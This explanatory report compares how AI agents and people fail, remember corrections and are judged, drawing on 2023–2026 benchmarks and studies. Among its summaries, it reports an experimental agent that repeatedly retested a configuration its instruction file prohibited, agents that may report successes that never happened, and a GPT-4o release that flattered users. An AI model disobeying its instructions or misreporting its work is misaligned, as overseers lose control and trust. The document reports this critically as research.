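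McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded a message correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. A person who follows the procedure letter by letter would find different shifts about equally hard. McCoy and colleagues later found that o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, was much better at such tasks but still showed some of the same sensitivity to probability.

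Tokenisation is another cause of errors that people don't share. A model receives text as tokens rather than separate letters, so it has more trouble counting the letters in a word, which a child can do by looking. Hardy suggests that children's invented spellings cause a similar problem, because even those a teacher can easily read break into unusual tokens.

Tokenisation is not a good explanation for every problem with letters, though. In the Spelling Bee, models were much worse at finding long words than short ones, while people were only slightly worse. Tuck and Verma checked whether this was because longer words contain more tokens. When they controlled for the number of letters, the number of tokens did not predict how well the Qwen3 models did.

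Tuck and Verma suggest instead that repeated letters make words such as "papa" and "illicit" improbable outputs outside a sentence. This would fit McCoy's theory, but they did not test it. They looked for a shared feature only after picking out the missed words, and they do not report how often the models found other words with repeated letters. The Qwen3 set-ups also ran with a setting that makes the model less likely to choose tokens already in the text, which might make words such as "papa" less likely too. The Claude and GPT-5-mini set-ups ran at their default settings and still mostly missed "data", so that setting can't be the only cause.

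An experiment with a damaged model gives some support to the idea that models and people find the same things difficult when their errors have the same causes. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures. They compared its errors with those of 88 people who had lost some of their language ability after a stroke. For six of eight types of response, including related words such as "dog" for "cat", the model and the patients tended to give that type of response to the same pictures (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50).

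The damaged model's errors did not reliably match those of people with brain injuries in two categories that depend on the sounds of words, such as saying "mat" for "cat". Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because the model chooses between words but has no stage that assembles their sounds. Because the experiment compared a deliberately damaged model with people who have brain injuries, it can't show how working agents compare with healthy people. It does show that a model can share part of the human order of difficulty without sharing all of it.

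### Do agents know which tasks they will fail?

If human difficulty is only a rough guide to where agents fail, an agent's own confidence might be a better one. It would need calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so an agent that is 90 per cent sure succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It would also need discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

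An agent can be well calibrated without reporting lower confidence on the jobs it gets wrong, or the reverse. Suppose the shop's agent reports 90 per cent confidence on each of 100 jobs and succeeds on 90. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show the developer which ten jobs to check. Another agent might report 99 per cent on every job it gets right and 95 per cent on every job it gets wrong. It is badly overconfident about its failures, but a developer who discovered the pattern could find them all by checking every job below 99 per cent.

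Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents in their Princeton study to rate their confidence after each task. They measured calibration by grouping tasks with similar confidence ratings and comparing each group's average rating with its success rate. They measured discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher rating.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both measures were slightly worse on GAIA's harder levels, with large differences between models.

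An agent can become better calibrated without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail. If it always reports 90 per cent confidence, its calibration improves when its success rate rises from 60 to 85 per cent, but its reports still don't distinguish successes from failures. Errors in a benchmark can also distort measured calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the airline tasks with faulty answer keys, calibration improved, because the faulty keys had made some correct and confident agents look overconfident.

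The Dutch puzzles allow a small comparison between Sol and a person. The better of the two people who attempted every puzzle failed on 78, leaving 47 of these blank because no answer seemed good enough. In one pass, Sol failed on 25. It gave wrong answers to 18 and reached its text limit before settling on an answer to the other seven. The person's blanks showed where they were stuck, as Schneier and Sanders would expect. But the models were told to give a word, so the comparison doesn't show what Sol would have done if told it could leave a puzzle blank.

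Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether models can tell in advance which problems are hard. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems and, in separate calls, rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rated difficulty and accuracy was only −0.185. Accuracy was lowest on the problems rated hardest, but the ratings were almost useless for separating the easier ones. Models answered about 67 per cent correctly in the quarter they rated easiest, 68 per cent in the next quarter, 59 per cent in the third and 38 per cent in the hardest.

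Each problem also had a version with an irrelevant passage added, which lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems rated easiest and 6.1 on those rated hardest, which suggests that errors were most likely where a reviewer would least expect them. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. When Akimitsu excluded such cases, the trend became weaker and statistically uncertain.

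The models rated the versions with the irrelevant passage slightly easier than the originals, by 0.18 points, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Despite the paper's title, Akimitsu did not ask the models how confident they were in their answers. The models made single attempts without tools. No people took the exam, so it is unknown whether economics students would have been misled less.

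The misled models gave few signs of error. Their final answers followed from their written reasoning 85 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without the irrelevant passage. Their answers were also about as stable over five attempts as without it. A reviewer who read the explanations for coherence, or reran the problems to see whether the answers changed, would have missed many of the errors that checking against a worked solution would have caught.

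## Does an agent learn from its mistakes while it is in use?

The fifth claim is that an agent doesn't learn from a mistake while it is in use. This is generally true of its weights. The agent that works on the shop's checkout this morning has the same weights as last night's, whatever went wrong overnight. But a lesson can also be written down as text that the agent reads, and researchers have begun to measure how well that works.

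### Four places to keep a correction

Suppose the agent runs a migration script, a program that changes a database's structure, on the shop's live database, and the checkout goes down for an hour. The developer then writes, "Never run the migration script on the live database." The effect of this instruction depends on where the developer puts it.

| Where the correction sits | Next step of the same job | Same user's next session | Another user's session | Next model version |
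| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current context | The agent can read it, unless a summary has dropped it | Lost | Absent | Lost |
| Memory file or database | The agent can read it while it is also in the context | Available if the agent saved it and the scaffold retrieves it | Absent, unless users share the memory | Survives, though the new model may apply it differently |
| Instructions edited by a person | Often no effect until the agent next loads the file | Loaded every time | Reaches everyone who uses the same instructions | Survives, though the new model may apply it differently |
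| Retrained weights | No effect | No effect until the company releases the new weights | Reaches every user of the new version | May disappear unless the company trains it in again |

A memory file lasts longer than the context, but the system has to retrieve the right note when it is needed. Many systems search for notes that resemble the new task. If next month's instruction is "add a column for gift messages", the search may miss a note about migration scripts, even though adding a column requires running one.

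A person can also write instructions that the agent doesn't have to search for. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both load a file of instructions when a session starts, so the developer can add the rule once for everybody who works on the shop's code. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that both products also support skills, which are saved documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. ChatGPT has a personal memory that carries over between one user's chats but isn't shared with other users.

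Retraining changes what the model tends to do but not the text it is given. It is also slow, and one organization's rule about a single script will probably never be included in training.

An agent can disobey any of the three kinds of text. *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, a 2026 paper on agents that run machine-learning experiments, describes an agent whose instruction file listed training for 100 passes through the data as a failure and prohibited testing it again. The agent tested it at least six more times over several runs, reasoning each time that the circumstances were now different. The shop could avoid relying on the agent's obedience by removing its permission to change the live database, which works whether or not the agent remembers the rule.

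### Repeating a mistake within one job

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated rooms, counts an error as a repeated mistake only if the agent could have avoided it by using its own history. For example, opening a container that the agent has already found to be unusable would count.

Some agents repeat such errors because their scaffold loses the record of them. *AMBER* (2026) shows three runs in which two web agents tried to empty a text field with an invalid command. One agent could only add to its notes, so the error stayed there and it never used the command again. The other kept rewriting its notes and dropped the error. It issued the command eight times in one run and seven in another, even though its reasoning had sometimes noted that the command didn't work. The paper uses these runs to illustrate the advantage of its own method, so they don't show how often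 the problem occurs.

An agent can repeat a mistake even when it has a record of it. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted agents that had reached a dead end in a visual puzzle, with different amounts of memory of the failure. None of the 126 retries completed the level. The agents usually opened with a different move, but 79 per cent of retries ended in exactly the same dead end, and agents with the full history returned to it at least as often as those without.

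This may be because the 24 written summaries of these failures missed the cause. They all attributed the failures to poor execution or missing observations, such as a click that didn't register, and none mentioned that the puzzle had run out of free holes. Similarly, the shop's agent might record that the migration "failed because the connection timed out". It would then remember the outage but have no reason to avoid causing another.

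### Carrying a lesson to the next task

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) showed early on that written lessons can help an agent. Their agent did household tasks in a text-only game, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. When an attempt failed, a language model wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent read up to three of these before it tried again. It had solved 130 of the 134 tasks after 12 rounds of learning, whereas an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. But the agent repeated the same tasks in the same rooms, so the experiment didn't test whether its lessons would help elsewhere.

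Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tried to carry lessons over to new tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and extracts general advice from the run. The agent searches this advice when it starts a similar task. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, success rates rose by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. On the shopping tasks, one model's success rate was 46.5 per cent with lessons from successful runs only and 49.7 per cent with lessons from failed runs as well.

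Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent. This gain is weaker evidence, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores can differ by that much between repeated runs of the benchmark.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory in the form of a "playbook" of separate entries, which the system adds to or corrects one at a time. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, this memory raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn against having a model rewrite the whole memory after each task. In an earlier system that did so, the notes shrank in a single step from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no memory.

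An agent's average score can rise even if it keeps making a particular mistake. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested for repeated mistakes more directly. They took 185 tasks that an agent had failed and gave it each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. Their published percentages imply that, without stored lessons, the agent solved 42 of the tasks on the first encounter but only 18 on all three.

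Kansal and colleagues then tested a system that stores lessons in weights. After a failure, the agent writes a few practice examples and uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the scaffold can load for similar tasks. The original weights do not change. This system solved 52 of the 185 tasks on the first encounter and 35 on all three encounters. Its corrections therefore lasted better (67 per cent against 43), but it still failed at least once on 150 tasks.

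The system also gives every task to the unmodified model first and loads an adapter only if that attempt fails. A failed first attempt does little harm when the task is a research question, but in the shop it would damage the live database before the adapter was loaded.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Researchers call improvement through a series of tasks continual learning. It is hard to measure because a strong agent can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its history and once without, and calculated

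gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores an average of 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have cryptic names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

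All 12 systems had a positive gain, from 6.2 to 25.4 per cent. So these agents learned while in use, as long as something preserved their history, but they missed most of the improvement possible in principle. They often kept using early, mistaken assumptions about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

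The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simply kept its full history in the context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach beats systems built to manage memory. Their figures for individual models are more mixed:

| Model | Memory | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Zhang and colleagues' playbook | 8.6% |
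| GPT-5.4 | Notepad kept by the model | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad kept by the model | 9.4% |

Mem0 did as well as the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad, though that difference is within the margin of error. The playbook's poor result is more striking, because it had done well in its developers' own tests and cost over three times as much to run as the full history. Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6, gained 23.9 per cent, but it worked through each series in one continuous conversation, so its result is weak evidence about files saved between sessions.

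Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Agents did 100 tasks in each field and received feedback after each task. Working through the tasks in sequence helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. The researchers also compared a library of skills the agent wrote with simply keeping the history, for two of the models in three fields. The average score, calculated from their results, was 0.47 without any history and 0.57 with either kind of memory. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less.

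The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system cleared 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Without a comparison run in which the agent had no history, it would be hard to tell whether these figures reflect a failure to learn. An agent with a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each level would have similar results, clearing about 46 per cent of the levels and finishing about 24 per cent of the tasks.

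### When the stored lesson is wrong

A saved memory can cause a mistake that an agent without it might have avoided. Suppose the shop's agent runs the migration script on a test copy of the database, sees that nothing breaks, and saves the rule "the migration script is safe to run". In its next session, the agent may follow this rule and run the script on the live database.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that kept records of past runs with agents that kept rules inferred from them. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents succeeded on average on 41 per cent of tasks with no memory, 53.5 per cent with records, 49.0 per cent with rules and 49.3 per cent with both. The best method, at 59.9 per cent, was to keep the records, write fresh advice from them when a task called for it, and discard the advice afterwards.

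Memory helped on average but made performance much worse in some cases. ExpeL, an older method that saves general rules, raised one model's success rate on household tasks from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent but cut a weaker model's from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent.

Deleting a wrong rule may not remove its effects. An agent that follows the rule leaves records of what it did, and a model that later looks for lessons in those records may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

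The playbook can also lower accuracy when agents have no reliable signal of whether they were right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, this happened on one financial task, where accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent, though the playbook still helped on another. Even a correct lesson can become outdated or be applied to the wrong person. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents whose answers were still influenced by an old memory after they had recognised a newer one, and agents that applied one user's preferences to other people.

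### Fifty encounters with one trap

To illustrate how much learning could matter, suppose an agent and a person each come across the same trap 50 times, and both start with a 20 per cent chance of falling into it. The agent's chance never changes, while the person's halves after every mistake. These figures are assumptions and don't come from any study.

The agent makes 50 × 0.2 = 10 mistakes on average. The person makes a first mistake after about 5 encounters, a second after about 10 more at the new rate of 10 per cent, and a third after about 20 more at 5 per cent. A fourth would take another 40, which usually goes past the fiftieth encounter. The person's exact average is 3.2 mistakes.

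A developer can change the instructions or the software for every instance of an agent at once, which matters when there are many instances. Without such a fix, a thousand instances would make 10,000 mistakes in total, while a thousand people who learn only from their own mistakes would make about 3,200. If a fully effective fix arrives after each instance has met the trap five times, the instances make only 1,000. They make fewer mistakes than the people as long as the fix arrives before the sixteenth encounter.

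People warn each other too, but an employer can't make a thousand employees read, remember and apply a warning at the same moment. An agent that did badly yesterday may therefore do much better today without having learned anything itself.

An update can also introduce a new error into every instance. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. A fix can also be too broad. An agent that learns to avoid all migration scripts may refuse to run one on a test copy, where the developer needs it.

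### Do people learn from their mistakes?

The person in the calculation may learn unusually well. The fingerprint examiners sometimes repeated an error months later, though that study did not test how they would respond to correction. Other studies have looked at what people do after learning the right answer.

In *Learning to Fail* (2008), Amy Beth Warriner and Karin Humphreys asked volunteers to recall words. When a volunteer had a word on the tip of the tongue, they let the volunteer struggle for 10 or 30 seconds before showing the answer. Two days later, those who had struggled for longer were more likely to get stuck on the same word again. Warriner and Humphreys suggest that the volunteers had practised the error.

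People can also find it hard to learn from their mistakes at work. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino studied the records of 71 heart surgeons using a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. One explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances. The puzzle agents similarly blamed a click, though probably not to protect their self-esteem.

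People and agents both repeat mistakes, and both can draw the wrong lesson from them. The main difference is that a developer who has taken down the checkout will usually remember it the next day without having to write it down, while an agent, by default, knows about the mistake in its next session only if it is in the notes it is given.

### A basic limit or an engineering gap?

Researchers disagree about whether better notes can close this gap. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks they can't. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models can't learn on the job, and that making them larger won't remove the need for a new architecture that can.

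Patel holds a less absolute version of this view. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student leaves at the first mistake, and the next has only written notes about what went wrong. Patel argues that nobody could learn the instrument this way. He still expects researchers to solve the problem, and gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as easily as people by 2032.

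Zhang and colleagues treat learning from mistakes during use as an engineering problem. They argue that text is easier to change than a model's weights, and that people can read it, remove wrong lessons from it or pass it to another model. They also think that language models, unlike people, learn better from long, detailed notes than from short, general ones.

Kansal and colleagues also work with existing models, but they want to put the lessons into weights because, they argue, notes leave the underlying model no more capable. On GAIA's research questions, their agent scored 10.3 points higher when it stored its reflections in adapters than when it read them as text. However, each adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so a team that moves to a new model version can keep its text notes but not its adapters.

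No experiment has settled the question. Kansal and colleagues used fairly small models with public weights, which may make less use of written advice than the largest models do. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes a model's weights. The answer may also depend on the lesson. A rule about a migration script fits in one sentence, but a developer's sense of which parts of the shop's code tend to break may be very hard to write down.

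## How do people predict what an agent will get right?

Suppose the shop's agent has just fixed the discount bug, and the developer must decide whether to give it the tax rule next. Nobody has tested this agent on tax rules, so the developer has to guess from what it has done so far. A wrong guess means either that the agent botches the job or that somebody does work by hand that the agent could have done. Economists and computer scientists have begun to study how people make such guesses. Their experiments mostly use models that give single answers, so the results apply to agents only indirectly.

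### Expectations before any evidence

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners. Workers who got no feedback expected another person to score 0.8 points more than they had, and an AI to score 3.0 points more.

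Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates using item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. People noticed that a partner was better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be much more correlated than a person's, although the real scores of both kinds of partner varied between topics in nearly the same way. Someone with this expectation who has seen the shop's agent write good code might trust it too readily with tax law.

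When the workers thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person, but they expected an AI to score about the same as on other sets. The experiment was run in January 2023, used models from before ChatGPT, and covered only trivia.

People still expect an AI to do worse on questions that humans find harder. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) collected 414 questions from international school maths tests and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would answer such questions correctly, and 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person would. For every 10-point rise in the share of adults who got a question wrong, predictions of a correct answer fell by about 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

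ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, actually got about 82 per cent of the questions right, and its results had no correlation with human difficulty. People expected it to get about 90 per cent of the easiest questions right and 65 per cent of the hardest, so they were too optimistic about the first group and too pessimistic about the second. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person perceives for an AI is a weighted average:

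perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree to which a person projects human difficulty onto the AI. It ranges from 0 for someone who correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI to 1 for someone who assumes they are as hard for the AI as for people.

The participants may have been reasonable to rely on human difficulty. It predicts where models fail on most of the tasks that researchers have measured, though often weakly, so it is a sensible first guess for somebody with no other information. The guess was wrong for this model on these questions. People may also keep relying on human difficulty after they have seen evidence against it, which would be more worrying.

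### What one answer changes

The same assumption affects what people conclude from a single success or failure. Suppose the developer thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent would succeed on 98 per cent of easy jobs and 60 per cent of hard ones, and a weak agent on 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The table shows the probability the developer should give to the agent being strong after watching it do one job.

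| What the developer sees | Chance that the agent is strong |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Success on an easy job | 55% |
| Success on a hard job | 75% |
| Failure on a hard job | 33% |
| Failure on an easy job | 9% |

A failure on an easy job lowers people's estimate of an agent's ability the most, because strong agents almost never fail on one. This reasoning works well for judging people, and standardised tests rely on something like it. It goes wrong if the jobs that are easy for people aren't easy for the agent.

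Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason about ChatGPT in this way. Participants estimated its chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and then revised their estimate. A failure on an easy question lowered estimates more than a failure on a hard one, but the published coefficients imply a difference of only about 5 percentage points. Difficulty had a larger effect after successes, with a correct answer to a hard question raising estimates by about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one.

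Participants who judged another person reacted more strongly to an easy failure than those who judged ChatGPT. Their extra drop was about 11 points, but only 114 people saw a person fail, and the difference from ChatGPT could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people judge an AI more harshly than a person for failing at something easy.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied the same kind of inference across many more subjects. They defined a "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that f will answer question x correctly. To measure it, they asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions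 from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. For example, a right answer about a television comedy didn't affect their estimate for an arithmetic question. One answer is much weaker evidence than a score on 12 questions, so this needn't conflict with the finding that people expect an AI's abilities to go together.

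Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict, from the text of the questions, when people's beliefs would change. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it identified which was which 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. For example, people who see an AI model get a simple question about colour wrong start to doubt its knowledge of chemistry too, but they learn little about that knowledge from a right answer.

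### Can a better model lead to worse decisions?

Vafa and colleagues argue that people can get worse results from a more capable model if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user works this out and gives it only arithmetic, so every answer is right. A second, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. Its user sees it handle the advanced problems, assumes it can do all maths, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds, so a third of its answers are wrong. Whether the second user is worse off than the first depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

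To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's estimated beliefs matched the answers of eight models. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who would rely on a model when at least 50 per cent sure it would be right, but the worst score for a user who needed to be 99 per cent sure. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

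But the scores for that cautious user were all between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the rest. The score also measures how accurate people's beliefs are, not how many wrong answers they use. Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and people trust 63 per cent of those wrong answers, while model B gets 60 wrong and people trust 61 per cent of them. B would score slightly better with a cautious user because people are a little more suspicious of its errors, but they would accept about 37 wrong answers from B and only 13 from A.

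The study therefore shows how a more capable model could do worse when people use it, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 did. It also relied on the small language model's predictions of what people would believe after a single answer, and all eight tested models are now old. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey as people get to know language models better. The later experiments described here test related ideas but don't repeat the comparison between weaker and stronger models.

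### Do strange mistakes put people off?

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a change in belief also changes what people do, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were useless, but some were closer to what a person might have said. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

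Parents who saw the less understandable mistakes lowered their opinion of Dewey's performance by 80 per cent more than those who saw the more understandable ones. At the end, parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to articles about parenting, and 39 per cent of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the second. Fewer of the first group also went on to use it, 1.3 per cent compared with 3.3 per cent, but those figures represent only about 6 people and 15.

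Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so parents who gave up on it because of a strange mistake may have missed out on good advice. They couldn't have known this from the conversations they saw, which were all failures. Strange mistakes are also easier for users to catch. A parent will notice at once that an answer is about baby food, but might not notice that a plausible answer addresses a slightly different question.

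Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to have a similar effect but did not find one. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right one. A participant whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth.

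The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

This result may not conflict with the maths experiment, where failing an easy problem lowered predictions of ChatGPT's success by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. With a reward of $0.50, a 5-point drop in the chance of success is worth about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues report a standard error of about 1 cent, so their data don't rule out an effect of that size. Bids also varied little with what participants had seen. The participants who bid $0.27 had watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten, yet someone who cared only about average earnings would bid that much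 for a 54 per cent chance of success. They may have disliked risk or doubted their own ability to describe a diagram to the tool.

The average bid can also hide what participants learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average unchanged.

Some results suggested that easy mistakes still mattered. Participants' general expectations of AI, measured by a questionnaire before and after, fell further when the errors were on simple diagrams (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

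### Matching expectations and being clear

Anthis and colleagues explain their result with two properties of an AI's pattern of successes and failures. Alignment here means that the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and can't do.

A calculator has both properties, though it is nothing like a person. It is far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because it does what they expect. A pattern can also be unexpected at first and still become clear. Suppose the shop's agent fails whenever a product name contains an accent. No developer would expect this, but one who notices the pattern can correct those names by hand and leave the rest to the agent.

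Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user who already expects the right pattern needs fewer examples to be sure of it. In the diagram experiment, both patterns were easy to see because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and all the errors came at one end. Participants may therefore have been equally sure of what the tool could do in both cases.

Anthis and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it. They suggest an experiment in which the errors are random or depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect people would then rely on the tool less. If they are right, failures on easy tasks are less of a problem for users than failures they can't see a pattern in.

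### Predicting what an AI will choose

Agents also make decisions that have no correct answer. The shop's agent might choose between a refund and a voucher for an unhappy customer, and the developer may assume it would choose as the developer would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this assumption in January 2025. The researchers had 300 people make nine choices about money and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. They compared the predictions with GPT-4o's choices.

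In one problem, people could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. He and colleagues summarise such results with a measure of relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = 1 − |P − A| / (|P − A| + |P − H|)

P is the average prediction, A is the AI's average choice and H is the average human choice. The measure is 1 if people predict the AI perfectly and 0 if they predict that it will choose exactly as people do. It was between 0.08 and 0.20 in all nine problems.

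Even these low values can be too high, because any distance from the human average raises the score, including distance in the wrong direction. In one gamble, people staked 32 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but GPT-4o staked 12. The prediction scored 0.15 even though it was further from GPT-4o's actual stake than the human average was.

People also assumed that the AI would share their tastes. Those who gave away more tokens predicted that it would be more generous, and those who took bigger risks predicted that it would take bigger risks. In September 2025, He and colleagues asked a separate group of 300 people to predict human choices, and found that they projected their own tastes to a similar degree. But their predictions were considerably more accurate than the predictions about the AI, since projection leads to smaller errors when most of the people being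 predicted choose roughly as the predictor does.

### Does experience correct these expectations?

People get better at predicting an AI's performance when they are told how it did. Two-thirds of the trivia workers saw their partner's real score after each set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and changed slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and their estimates for individual topics did not yet match the real scores.

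Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more practice and a simpler pattern to learn. In each of 60 rounds, participants chose either an AI or a random person to solve a maths problem, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. The AI solved 66 per cent of all problems, while people solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems.

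How the researchers presented the AI affected how many participants found this policy. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 55 per cent of participants found the best policy and 34 per cent used the AI for everything. When the researchers described it as a black box, 73 per cent found the best policy and 15 per cent used the AI for everything. Most people in both groups therefore learned a pattern that didn't match what humans find difficult.

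The two groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier and larger sample, the black-box description also reduced the share of participants who used the AI for everything, but it didn't help more people find the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems in the second sample as grade-school or high-school level.

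General familiarity with AI seems to help less than feedback on a particular task. He et al. found no evidence that people who used AI more often made better predictions or projected their own tastes less. But this result only compares people with different habits, and those habits may have given them little practice at predicting choices about money.

A developer usually gets worse feedback than the people in these experiments, who learned at once whether each answer was right. The shop's agent may report a success that never happened, and the developer may find out weeks later or not at all. The developer also learns nothing about jobs the agent never gets. In the model Dreyfuss and Raux use, a firm that never gives an AI any work can stay pessimistic about it indefinitely, because it never sees a result that would change its mind. A developer who stops giving the agent database jobs after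 one bad failure may likewise not notice when a new version of the AI model can do them.

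## Which judgments of reliability carry over from people to agents?

Suppose the shop hires a junior programmer in the same week that it starts using the agent. After watching the programmer do a dozen jobs, the developer will have a fairly good idea of how far to trust them, because the developer already knows a lot about people. People usually learn simple skills before difficult ones, they remember what they did last week, and they rarely change much overnight. The developer can conclude less about the agent from the same dozen jobs, but how much less depends on what the developer is judging.

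### From one job to the next

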